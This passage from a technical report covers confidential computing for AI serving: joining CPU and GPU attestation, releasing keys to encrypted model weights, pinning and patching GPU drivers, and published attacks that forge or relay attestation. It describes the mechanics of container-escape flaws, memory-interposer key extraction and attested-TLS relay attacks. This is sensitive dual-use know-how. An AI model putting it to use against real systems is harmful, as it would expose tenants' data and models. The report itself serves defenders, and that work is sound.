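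The customer then has to learn the result of the GPU check, and one way is to include the GPU's report in the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Manifold Labs and Intel that puts the GPU's results and other machine details into the user-data field of the CPU's quote. That field has only 64 bytes, too few for 64 measurement records, so the quote presumably contains a hash of this data. *C8s* also adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report for the whole machine, with the CPU as the anchor of trust.

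Intel's Trust Authority can attest TDX and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs together. Its client collects both kinds of evidence and sends them in one request. Intel checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, and places NVIDIA's token inside its own. In Intel's sample, the combined token expires after five minutes. Intel can also run NVIDIA's verifier locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

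The combined token does not by itself prove that the GPU and the virtual machine share a server, because Intel's description allows the GPU to be on a remote one. A customer still has to check that the virtual machine runs software that collects evidence from the GPU the virtual machine actually uses.

| Method | What joins the reports | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared nonce | both reports contain the same fresh value | an operator can relay the nonce |
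| Connection certificate | the CPU's report identifies the connection that delivers the GPU's result | depends on the software in the virtual machine |
| GPU report inside the CPU's report | one CPU signature covers both | depends on the software in the virtual machine |
| Intel's combined service | one token with both results | needs Intel's service, usually NRAS too, and does not itself show that the GPU is attached |
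| Direct access (TDX Connect, SEV-TIO) | a trusted component on the CPU side obtains the GPU's evidence | needs newer hardware and software |

### A test on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports a test of these methods by a security company. CENSUS had early access to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Intel's combined service did not work there because of compatibility problems, so the team joined the reports by hand:

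1. A client sent a nonce to a server program inside the confidential virtual machine.
2. The server created a new key pair and certificate. It put the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the TDX quote.
3. The client checked the quote's signature, its measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate. It now knew that the connection ended inside the virtual machine it had just checked.
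5. The server confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in development mode. It then attested the GPU and returned a token over this connection.
6. The client checked the token with NVIDIA's service and applied its own policy. It then uploaded the workload through the same server.

In step 5, the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report. The client therefore relied on the server to ask for a new report instead of reusing an old one. That is reasonable only if the client recognises the server's measurements and trusts the code they identify.

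The basic attestation process worked, but some of the measurements were hard to interpret. CENSUS rebuilt the Quoting Enclave from source and got the same hash as Intel. It could not do this for the TDX module because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. Google provided a tool for checking the virtual machine's firmware but not the full source code. A customer could therefore confirm that the TDX module and the firmware matched the vendors' values, but could not inspect what they did.

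CENSUS also found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a quote and sign it again, and the certificates would still look correct. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the customer still has to trust Intel as well as NVIDIA.

CENSUS advises customers to compare the fields of a token from Intel's service with the original quote, since otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. The team found a bug in the service that showed the need for this check, and reported it to Intel.

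These results come from a preview in early 2025. Google Cloud later announced in *From clicks to clusters* that confidential H100 machines were generally available and that it now fills in TDX's runtime measurement registers, which record the later stages of start-up.

### Releasing the key to encrypted weights

Attestation matters most when access to a secret depends on it. A company that has trained a valuable model may want to run it on hardware that another firm controls. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes an arrangement in which the hardware's operator stores the model's weights but cannot read them.

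The model owner first builds a virtual machine image with the serving program, the GPU driver and a small attestation program, and records the measurements this image should produce. The owner then encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a service that releases secrets only under stated conditions. The operator receives the image and the encrypted weights, turns on confidential mode and starts the virtual machine.

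The verifier sends a nonce, and the virtual machine collects the CPU's and GPU's reports. The broker must also confirm that it is sending the key to this virtual machine and not to the operator. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) solves this by hashing the nonce together with the encrypted connection's public key and details of the session and workload. The SHA-512 hash is 64 bytes, which is exactly what fits in the quote.

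The same paper sets four conditions for releasing a secret, all of which must hold:

release = valid cryptography ∧ allowed platform ∧ allowed application ∧ matching binding

Its design covers only the CPU. With a GPU, the verifier has to check a second set of signatures, and the owner has to decide which GPU models and firmware are acceptable.

| Check before the key is released | How the answer is reached |
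|---|---|
| Both reports have valid signatures and certificate chains | signature check |
| Neither report relies on a revoked certificate | signed answer from the vendor; **policy decision** if a certificate is on hold |
| The nonce and the connection's public key match | exact comparison |
| The CPU's firmware is recent enough | **policy decision** |
| The virtual machine is an approved image | comparison with a list; **policy decision** about what goes on it |
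| The GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's manifests | comparison with signed values |
| The GPU model, driver and VBIOS versions are allowed | **policy decision** |
| Debugging is off on both the CPU and the GPU | comparison; **policy decision** to require it |

If every check passes, the broker sends the key over the encrypted connection, and the virtual machine can decrypt the weights and load them onto the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can see plaintext weights, prompts or the KV cache to be inside the attested area.

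In Intel's sample token, the GPUs pass every check, but the TDX section marks the CPU's firmware as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories. The token dates from June 2026, and the firmware's security level from May 2025. All the signatures are valid, so no cryptographic check would stop the key's release. The owner's policy could be to refuse the machine, or to accept it after reading the advisories and deciding that they don't matter for this workload.

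Intel's shortest sample policy checks only the overall GPU result, so it would accept this machine. Intel says most of its examples are fragments to combine into a complete policy, but an owner who copied only this one would not check the CPU's status.

The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* makes the platform operator partly responsible for choosing the reference values, even though the system is meant to keep the weights from that operator. The owner of the weights should therefore check the registered values or calculate them independently. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the system does not protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Such an administrator could approve a malicious image, and every later check, working as designed, would accept it.

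### After the key has been released

CENSUS compares a key broker with a virtual security chip, or vTPM, which creates the key inside the virtual machine and releases it there only if the machine's measurements match the expected values. The vTPM needs no outside service, but nobody outside can revoke the key. A broker suits a model owner better, because the owner may later want to withdraw access and the broker can refuse the next key request. However, it cannot take back a key that a virtual machine already has.

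Patidar and colleagues repeat the checks while the machine runs. Their system rents GPUs from anonymous owners, so it has little other basis for trust. Each virtual machine must pass attestation to receive the key to its encrypted disk and finish starting. It must then produce new CPU and GPU reports about every 72 minutes to remain eligible for work. This limits how long the service relies on an old result, but a problem that begins just after one check could go unnoticed until the next.

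The system also ties each virtual machine to the IP address from its first successful check. This makes it harder to start a copy of the encrypted disk on another network. But if the owner's address changes, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible.

A report on the virtual machine may not identify the program that receives the key. In Kubernetes, one machine can run many containers that start after its initial measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two of these containers would produce the same attestation even if their code differed. Without a further check, either could obtain the other's secrets. Confidential AI, which runs C8s, therefore added a way to identify each workload before the broker sends it a key.

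Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can also be a threat, because they can open a command line as root inside a virtual machine that passed every check. Their system, EnclaveX, first attests the virtual machine and GPU. A measured module in the operating-system kernel then hashes the AI program, and a separate service gives the decryption key only to that program. The module also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. In their tests on an H200, the extra layer caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

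## Pinning the driver and firmware

Driver pinning means allowing only chosen versions of the GPU driver and its firmware to run. Attestation alone does not block old firmware with known flaws, because NVIDIA's old releases normally still have valid signatures.

### What the driver's version decides

The driver starts the GPU, writes its page tables and triggers memory scrubbing. In confidential mode it also holds the encryption keys. A mistake in any of these jobs can expose data even if the chip works correctly.

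Much of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, so an older driver brings older firmware with it. The VBIOS has its own version.

On an ordinary shared server, the operator installs one driver on the host, and every tenant's containers use that version. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, and NVIDIA (2025) tells operators not to install it on the host. The tenant chooses the version but also has to patch the driver.

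| Software | Who installs it on an ordinary shared host | Who installs it in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and the firmware it carries | operator | tenant, in the virtual machine image |
| VBIOS | operator | operator, but the tenant can check the version |
| NVIDIA's tools for containers | operator | whoever builds the image, if it runs containers |

### From a package lock to an allowed list

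The simplest way to pin the driver is with a setting in the package manager, the program that installs updates. NVIDIA's *Ubuntu packaging changes for 590+, branch and version locking for Debian/Ubuntu* announces two "pinning packages" for each new driver release. One keeps a machine on a branch, such as 580, where it still receives fixes, and the other keeps it on a single release, such as 580.105.08.

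Other software has to stay fixed too. The installer compiles the driver for one version of the operating-system kernel, and the cloud company Servercore warns that changing the kernel makes the driver fail. CUDA's two main compatibility features normally let programs run on a driver from a different CUDA release. Confidential mode supports neither, so the CUDA libraries and the driver have to change together.

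A package lock prevents accidental changes, but anyone with root access can remove it. To prove which versions are running, a customer puts the driver, kernel, CUDA libraries and serving program in one image and has the key broker release secrets only to an image with the expected hash. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the hash to be registered before a production key is released.

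The verifier can also refuse GPUs by version. NVIDIA includes the driver and VBIOS versions in its attestation results, and customers can write rules about them in Rego, a policy language. The sample policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* has no version rule, so it would accept any release with matching measurements. It may not check the measurements properly either, because the field it tests contains "success" or "fail", and Rego treats any text as true. Unless an earlier check catches the failure, a GPU with the wrong measurements would pass. A safer rule requires the field to equal "success".

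By default, Intel's attestation service issues a signed token even when a machine fails the customer's policy, and lists the failed policy in the token. The customer's software therefore has to check for failed policies as well as verify the signature, or it would accept a machine that failed.

### Attaching a GPU to a passthrough driver

To give a virtual machine a whole GPU, the operator usually first binds the GPU to vfio-pci, a placeholder driver on the host. This stops the host's own programs from using the GPU, so the hypervisor can pass it to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a tool that does this for every GPU on a Kubernetes server.

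This step determines which system can use the GPU. It doesn't control which version of NVIDIA's driver runs there, and the virtual machine may well contain an old one. The step is therefore separate from pinning, and it is also unrelated to the cryptographic binding of attestation reports. The operator can undo it, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest operator.

### What a pinned driver misses

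NVIDIA fixes driver flaws several times a year. In the summer of 2025, it fixed a flaw that let an attacker reach memory outside the permitted bounds. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23277* (2025) rates this flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) The January 2026 bulletin covered a flaw that could let a malicious virtual machine attack the vGPU manager in the hypervisor.

Nvidia's May 2026 bulletin listed fixes for 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8. It is a "use-after-free" bug, in which the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills that memory with other data may be able to run code with the driver's privileges. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026) lists Linux fixes for three branches: 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. The US cybersecurity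 agency CISA knew of no attacks when the record came out.

Pinning to a combination that a manufacturer has tested can leave these flaws open. Lenovo lists two servers that it validated for confidential mode, each with an exact driver version. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* gives the versions that NVIDIA fixed in October 2025, which allows a comparison:

| Lenovo's validated driver | October 2025 fixes | May 2026 fix for CVE-2026-24187 |
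|---|---|---|
| 570.172.08 | missing (needs 570.195.03) | none listed for this branch |
| 580.105.08 | included (since 580.95.05) | missing (needs 580.159.03) |

A customer on the 570 branch therefore has to change branches to get the May fix. According to FreeBSD's *Security update to latest Legacy Branch of drivers 580.159.04*, NVIDIA gave no information about branches past the end of their support.

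The urgency of the May fix depends on who can run programs on the machine. The attacker needs an ordinary account or job there, which every tenant of a shared server has. OSG (2026) told its members to patch shared GPU systems first. A confidential virtual machine that runs only a serving program is less exposed, since an attacker would first have to break into that program. An operator asked in NVIDIA's forum whether servers cut off from the internet needed the patch. Disconnecting a server keeps out remote intruders, but it doesn't stop a malicious user or a malicious program that someone carries in.

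### How an update can stop a healthy service

A new driver changes the image's hash and usually the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for the new release, so its own checks can still pass. But the customer's list contains only the old hash, so the key broker refuses the new image. If an automatic update reaches a whole cluster, each virtual machine may lose access to the model's weights at its next restart, even though nothing is wrong with it.

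Staying on an old driver can also break attestation. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the fuses that the attestation report measures. NVIDIA warns that drivers before 550.127.05 do not recognise this repair. A customer pinned to 550.90.07 could therefore see a GPU fail attestation after a repair, even though no software had changed. The error is a measurement mismatch, which tampering would also cause. NVIDIA advises upgrading the driver.

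Testing also takes time. NVIDIA's *Early Access* lists the versions the company validated for confidential containers on Kubernetes and warns that "Any other combination has not been evaluated". After an urgent bulletin, a customer may temporarily have to choose between a tested combination and a patched one.

### Escapes through the container toolkit

On a shared host, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit needs patching as well as the driver. Containers use the host's kernel and GPU driver, and the toolkit connects each new container to them. Part of the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host, so a flaw there can let code in a container escape.

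Wiz, a cloud security company, came across such a flaw in 2024. Its researchers were investigating whether customers who share a GPU could reach each other's models and prompts through NVIDIA's software. They set that work aside when they found an easier route through the toolkit.

CVE-2024-0132 is a race condition in which an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. A malicious container image could use this to mount the host's entire file system inside the container. The mount was read-only, but Linux still lets programs write to sockets (special files for exchanging messages) on a read-only mount. The attacker could therefore send commands to the host's container software, which runs them as root.

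**CVE-2025-23266** is simpler, and an image that exploits it can be defined in three lines. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this helper inherited settings from the container image, including one that sets which library a Linux program loads first. The attacker puts a malicious library in the image and names it in that setting, and the helper loads it.

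Both flaws could give an attacker full control of the host, including every other customer's data and models. Exploiting them does not require breaking the GPU's own isolation, and neither page tables nor MIG would help.

| | CVE-2024-0132 | CVE-2025-23266 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9.0 out of 10 | 9.0 out of 10 |
| Affected toolkit versions | up to 1.16.1 | up to 1.17.7 |
| Fixed toolkit version | 1.16.2 | 1.17.8 |
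| Fixed GPU Operator version | 24.6.2 | 25.3.1 |
| Date of NVIDIA's bulletin | 26 September 2024 | 15 July 2025 |

The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's tool for installing this software on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected by the second flaw, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container Toolkit+4* (2025) lists it as fixed. Wiz tells only users of earlier versions to install the patched toolkit separately, which suggests that 25.3.1 has the fix. An administrator can confirm this by checking that the installed toolkit is version 1.17.8 or later.

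In April 2025, Trend Micro reported that the first fix was incomplete and could still leave systems open to an escape. Sites that stayed on version 1.16.2 could also be exposed to the second flaw if they used the Container Device Interface (CDI), the toolkit's alternative way of connecting GPUs. CDI protected sites from the first flaw, but on toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the second flaw affected only sites that used CDI.

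Tenants cannot install these fixes on a host they don't own. After the first flaw, AWS released new machine images with the patched toolkit, according to Wiz (2024). Wiz advises cloud companies to add a stronger barrier between customers than containers alone, such as virtual machines. Confidential mode adds further protection, but if several containers share one confidential virtual machine, an escape from one container would still expose the data in all of them.

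### Rollback to an older signed version

A dishonest operator could mount a rollback attack by reinstalling an old VBIOS with a known flaw, or by starting an old copy of the customer's image that passed every check when it was new.

NVIDIA can stop an old driver or firmware version from passing attestation by revoking the certificate behind its reference measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, the verifier's default settings accept a certificate only if its status is "good", so a revoked version would fail for everyone who kept the defaults. That would protect customers who never read security bulletins, but it could also shut down services that still depend on the old version. NVIDIA's description of its attestation results includes a field for the revocation reason but names no driver withdrawn over a security flaw. NVIDIA also uses a temporary status, "certificate hold",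 to mark early-access software, so a customer who needs an early-access fix has to change the verifier's settings to allow it.

Customers can act sooner by setting their own minimum version, but two mistakes are easy to make. Driver versions arrive as text, and comparing them character by character wrongly ranks 580.95.05 above 580.159.03, because 9 is greater than 1. The other mistake is to set a single minimum for all branches. A minimum of 580.159.03 would accept 595.58.03, which lacks the May 2026 fix. A list of exact versions avoids both problems.

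To prevent a rollback of the driver or other software that runs on the CPU, the customer has to remove the old image's hash from the list of approved images. A version rule for the GPU's report is not enough, because that report does not cover the driver, and most of the flaws described above are in CPU software.

Some firmware updates are also hard to reverse. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA does not support downgrading a Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, though the document does not specify whether the hardware blocks the attempt. NVIDIA also states that the first confidential-mode release on the 580 branch requires 1.8.0 on the H100 and H200. A customer who leaves the 570 branch to get the May 2026 fix may therefore need the operator to upgrade the firmware with no supported way to go back.

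NVIDIA decides what to revoke, the owner of the weights decides what the key broker accepts, and the operator decides when to update the VBIOS. If the owner raises the minimum VBIOS version before the operator has installed it, the model goes offline.

### A policy for one serving cluster

Suppose a company serves a secret model on four rented servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs each. Each GPU belongs to its own confidential virtual machine, so there are 32 of them. They run only the serving program, with no containers and no remote login. In early May 2026, the company's policy looks like this:

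| Item | Rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine image | hash of image A, which contains driver 580.105.08 | model owner |
| Driver version in the GPU's report | exactly 580.105.08 | model owner |
| VBIOS version | on the owner's list | model owner, after agreeing a date with the operator |
| Certificate status | "good", with no early-access software | model owner |
| Automatic updates | off inside the image | model owner |
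| Host | GPUs bound to vfio-pci, no NVIDIA driver | operator |

The owner also sets deadlines for security fixes: seven days if an attacker would first have to break into the serving program, and two days if outsiders can run their own code in the virtual machine. When NVIDIA publishes its May bulletin, the seven-day deadline applies. The company then takes these steps:

1. It builds image B with driver 580.159.03 and matching CUDA libraries, and leaves everything else unchanged.
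2. It confirms that NVIDIA has published reference measurements for the new driver. It then starts image B on one GPU with a test key and checks attestation, speed and the model's answers.
3. It adds image B's hash and driver version to the approved list, but keeps image A there for now. Each entry pairs a hash with a driver version, so the broker rejects a mixture of the two.
4. It replaces four virtual machines at a time. Each one finishes its current requests and shuts down, the operator resets the GPU, and image B starts, passes attestation and receives the key to the weights.
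5. It removes image A from the list and confirms that the broker now refuses it.

The company cannot update the driver inside a running virtual machine, because a new driver can load only after a GPU reset. If each replacement takes 20 minutes, the eight rounds last 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the cluster runs at seven-eighths capacity throughout.

Step 5 is easy to forget because the service already works without it. Until the company completes it, the operator can start image A again and obtain the key. The company also has to make sure no copy of image A is still running, since any running copy would still have the key.

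If image B fails its tests, the company can keep image A past the deadline only if the model owner signs an exception with an end date. Meanwhile, the company can reduce the risk by limiting who may send requests. If someone could exploit the flaw through the serving program, the safer choice is to take the model offline until a working image is ready.

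## How attestation has been forged or redirected

A customer who checks an attestation report relies on four assumptions: the signing keys are still secret, the report comes from the machine that will handle the data, the connection ends at that machine, and the CPU really isolates the virtual machine. Researchers found ways around each of them in 2025 and 2026. The attacks exploited the CPU, or the links between the CPU, the GPU and the customer, and none of them broke NVIDIA's signing keys.

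### Reading attestation keys out of encrypted memory

An Intel server signs its quotes with an attestation key. A second key, unique to the processor and certified by Intel, authenticates the first. Both belong to small protected programs, so they should appear in main memory only when encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed how to extract the second key from a server with DDR5, the memory type in current servers. The machine passed attestation with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate".

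The researchers recorded memory traffic by putting an interposer between the processor and one memory module. They built the set-up for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which its operator already has.

An interposer sees only ciphertext, but Intel's memory encryption is deterministic. It calculates each encrypted block C from a key K, the memory address A and the plaintext P:

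C = E(K, A, P)

Nothing in this formula changes over time, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext across the wires both times. The encrypted link between a confidential virtual machine and its GPU avoids this by using a new number for every message. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers also had stronger memory encryption, but it covered at most 512 MB. To cover up to 1 TB on servers, Intel gave up the stronger encryption and protection against replayed data.

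An attacker who knows which values a program will write can therefore build a dictionary of their ciphertexts. Intel's signing program made this possible. For each signature, it picks a secret random number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using a table with one entry for every possible value of those bits. The attacker records the encrypted entries as the program fills the table, then recognises them when the program reads them back. If each lookup depends on four bits, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups give away all 256 bits of k. The private key d then follows from the finished signature:

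d = (s × k − z) ÷ r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature.

Anyone with the processor's key could certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any quote, on any computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest trust level. A customer's list of approved images does not stop such forgeries, because the forger can copy the approved values into the quote.

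Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. This protection does not cover the wires between the processor and memory, and the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

Protecting only the attestation keys would not be enough, because TEE.fail also works on other secrets. The researchers extracted a private key from the protected program on one node of Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Software can make it harder to build the dictionaries that the attack uses to match encrypted values to their contents, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that these countermeasures would probably be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had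 used TEE.fail outside research.

Attackers can also get keys from outdated firmware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how this affected a Meta service. Researchers had already published ways to extract keys from old versions of AMD's SEV-SNP firmware, and compromised firmware could report a false version. Meta now reads the version from a certificate that AMD signs, which the firmware cannot forge.

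### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues next used their forged CPU quotes to get past NVIDIA's attestation. They targeted dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running containers in confidential virtual machines. They presented a forged TDX quote together with a GPU report from a different computer, and both passed. A notebook server and a chat page for a language model then appeared to be attested but ran without any TEE protection, so an operator could have read every prompt.

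The GPU report was authentic but did not identify the machine that would use the GPU, so an operator could relay the customer's nonce to a GPU elsewhere.

Measured software inside a confidential virtual machine normally prevents this by checking its own GPU. But the customer can identify that software only from the CPU's report, so someone who can forge the report can skip the check and claim that it succeeded. In comments quoted by SecurityWeek, the researchers called confidential virtual machines "the trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system.

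It is unclear whether NVIDIA has changed its reports since then. Intel's combined attestation service does not solve the problem. Direct access (TDX Connect or SEV-TIO) comes closest to a lasting fix because it would stop a dishonest operator from pairing a sound CPU with a distant GPU. But it would not stop someone with a stolen CPU key, because the customer still learns about the GPU through the CPU's report.

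### Connections that end at the wrong machine

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, opens with a handshake in which both sides agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client also learns what software the server runs. Many designs send the report during the handshake.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two studies of these designs. Both used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

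**Diversion attacks** redirect a client to the wrong server. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) studied two protocols, including one from Intel, that send an attestation report in place of the usual certificate. The client then knows that the server runs approved software, but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore pass the connection to another machine running the same software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes this as dangerous only if someone can physically attack that machine. An attacker with an interposer and their own server would meet that condition.

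In a **relay attack**, the client accepts a report from a machine other than the one it is connected to. The attacker passes the client's request to a genuine server, collects the report, and presents it to the client over a separate connection. To prevent this, the server includes a value in the report meant to tie it to one connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues tested seven such values in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026).

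| Value in the report | Known users |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta, in early 2026 |
| Separate random number for attestation | none named |
| "Early exporter", which TLS derives from the client's first message | none named |
| Server's public key | none named |
| Attestation number and early exporter | none named |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
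| Attestation number, early exporter and server's public key | an early draft of an internet standard |

None of the seven versions prevented relay attacks. The server creates the report before the connection has the key that will encrypt the user's data, so the report cannot refer to that key. Including the client's random numbers in the report doesn't stop a relay, because an attacker can forward them. Including the server's public key makes a relay harder because the attacker also needs the matching private key, but every version that relied on this failed once the private key leaked.

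### How much a leaked connection key matters

The flaw is registered as CVE-2026-33697 and rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) states that an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could also expose the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although nobody has shown that this exposed a key in attested TLS.

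*TEE Anchor* treats designs that include the server's certificate in the report as robust, on the assumption that only a physical attack could leak the server's connection key. Sardar and colleagues reject that assumption. The disagreement matters less if the attacker is an operator with an interposer, who may be able to forge reports outright. Relay attacks matter more when an attacker can steal a connection key through a lesser flaw but can't get the attestation key.

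The severity scores are a poor guide to the overall danger. Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries, but three of them cover the same Cocos AI flaw. Another, which Edgeless Systems rates between 9 and 10, is a failure to detect substituted container images, which is a different problem from relaying. The researchers also compare their score of 7.5 with TEE.fail, which has no score because Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. TEE.fail can do more damage than many scored flaws.

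### Responses to the TLS attacks

The researchers first told a vendor about the relay attacks in October 2025, and the responses came over the following year.

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | acknowledged the attack in February 2026; had no patch when the CVE appeared in March |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | archived the vulnerable code on 22 July |
| Authors of the affected draft standard | withdrew it on 23 July |
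| Edgeless Systems | published an advisory on 29 July |
| Privasys | moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
| Meta | changed the value that ties the report to the connection |

In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable. Automatic scanners may not flag version 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, because the machine-readable part of the CVE record lists it as fixed, although the record's text lists it as affected.

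Trail of Bits had already carried out a long security review of Meta's service. It found that the attestation reports were not guaranteed to be fresh, but it missed the relay attack. Sardar (2026) attributed this to the review's lack of formal methods in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an internet standards mailing list. An ordinary code review can confirm that a program follows its design and still miss an attack on the design itself.

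The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. According to slides by Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The group has not settled whether attestation should happen during the handshake, after it, or both. One proposal keeps attestation in the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. In an individual draft that is not an IETF position, Sardar and colleagues argue that the second round makes the first unnecessary.

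### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers' preferred fix is for the server to create the report after the handshake and include a value derived from the connection's final keys. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the server, each with different keys, so a report made for one does not match the other. The researchers also designed an improvement for attestation during the handshake, but it ties the report only to the keys that protect the handshake, not to those that protect the user's data.

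Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, proposes attesting a virtual machine before opening any connection and giving it a secret only if it passes. A machine without the secret cannot take part in later connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product built this way, and correctly stresses that the flaw lies in the protocol, not the hardware. However, the channel that delivers the secret must itself be securely bound to the attested machine.

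*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, a system for services that can't easily change their software. The server proves that its half of the current key exchange came from inside the confidential virtual machine. The client holds back sensitive data until it has checked this proof, then uses the connection normally. The tests ran on Hygon processors, so they do not show how the system performs on Intel or AMD.

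### False reports signed with genuine keys

Some attacks produce a false report by interfering with the CPU before it signs. They don't need to steal a key, so revoking leaked keys doesn't stop them.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used an interposer that prevents selected writes from reaching DDR5 memory, so the old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly. Server memory encryption cannot detect this because it does not record how recent the data is. The parts for one interposer cost $159, excluding labour, and someone can install it within minutes. It works at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. Once it is installed, the attack runs entirely in software.

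On Intel TDX, the DDRop attack gave the researchers control over memory that only Intel's trusted firmware should manage. They could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory and switch it back while its attestation status stayed the same. They could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its recorded measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's firmware then signed the false measurement. TDX has a stronger memory-integrity setting that prevents the first attack but not the second. DDRop also interferes with virtual machines under AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

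AMD's system has had more trouble with attacks that need no extra hardware. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how malicious boot firmware can misdirect data inside the processor while SEV-SNP is starting, corrupting the table that keeps the hypervisor out of confidential virtual machines. The operator can then forge attestation reports or run a customer's virtual machine in debug mode without SEV-SNP detecting this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*, the ETH Zurich researchers disclosed the attack in April 2026 and reported that it always succeeds. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), targeted the same table and affected every AMD processor generation that supports SEV-SNP.

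Two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that both let a malicious host read data inside a confidential virtual machine. Mior can also change the virtual machine's memory and fake its signed report.

| Attack | Protection attacked | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | an interposer and control of the operating system | forged Intel quotes from a stolen key |
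| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | brief physical access, then control of the host's software | false measurement in a genuine TDX report |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the boot firmware | forged report |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | control of the hypervisor, among other things | forged report |

An operator can also attack through data that the attestation report does not cover. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code, which the operating system runs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes BadAML, an attack that uses these tables. Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an SEV-SNP server. TDX can measure the tables, but a customer also needs trusted reference values to compare the measurements with, and according to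 the article, Google Cloud published none.

Vendors can often repair flaws of this kind. StackWarp, another attack on SEV-SNP, could recover a private key from a single faulty signature. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD released processor updates in July and October 2025, before the attack became public in January 2026. Customers can require such fixes by setting a minimum firmware version.

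### What Intel and AMD exclude

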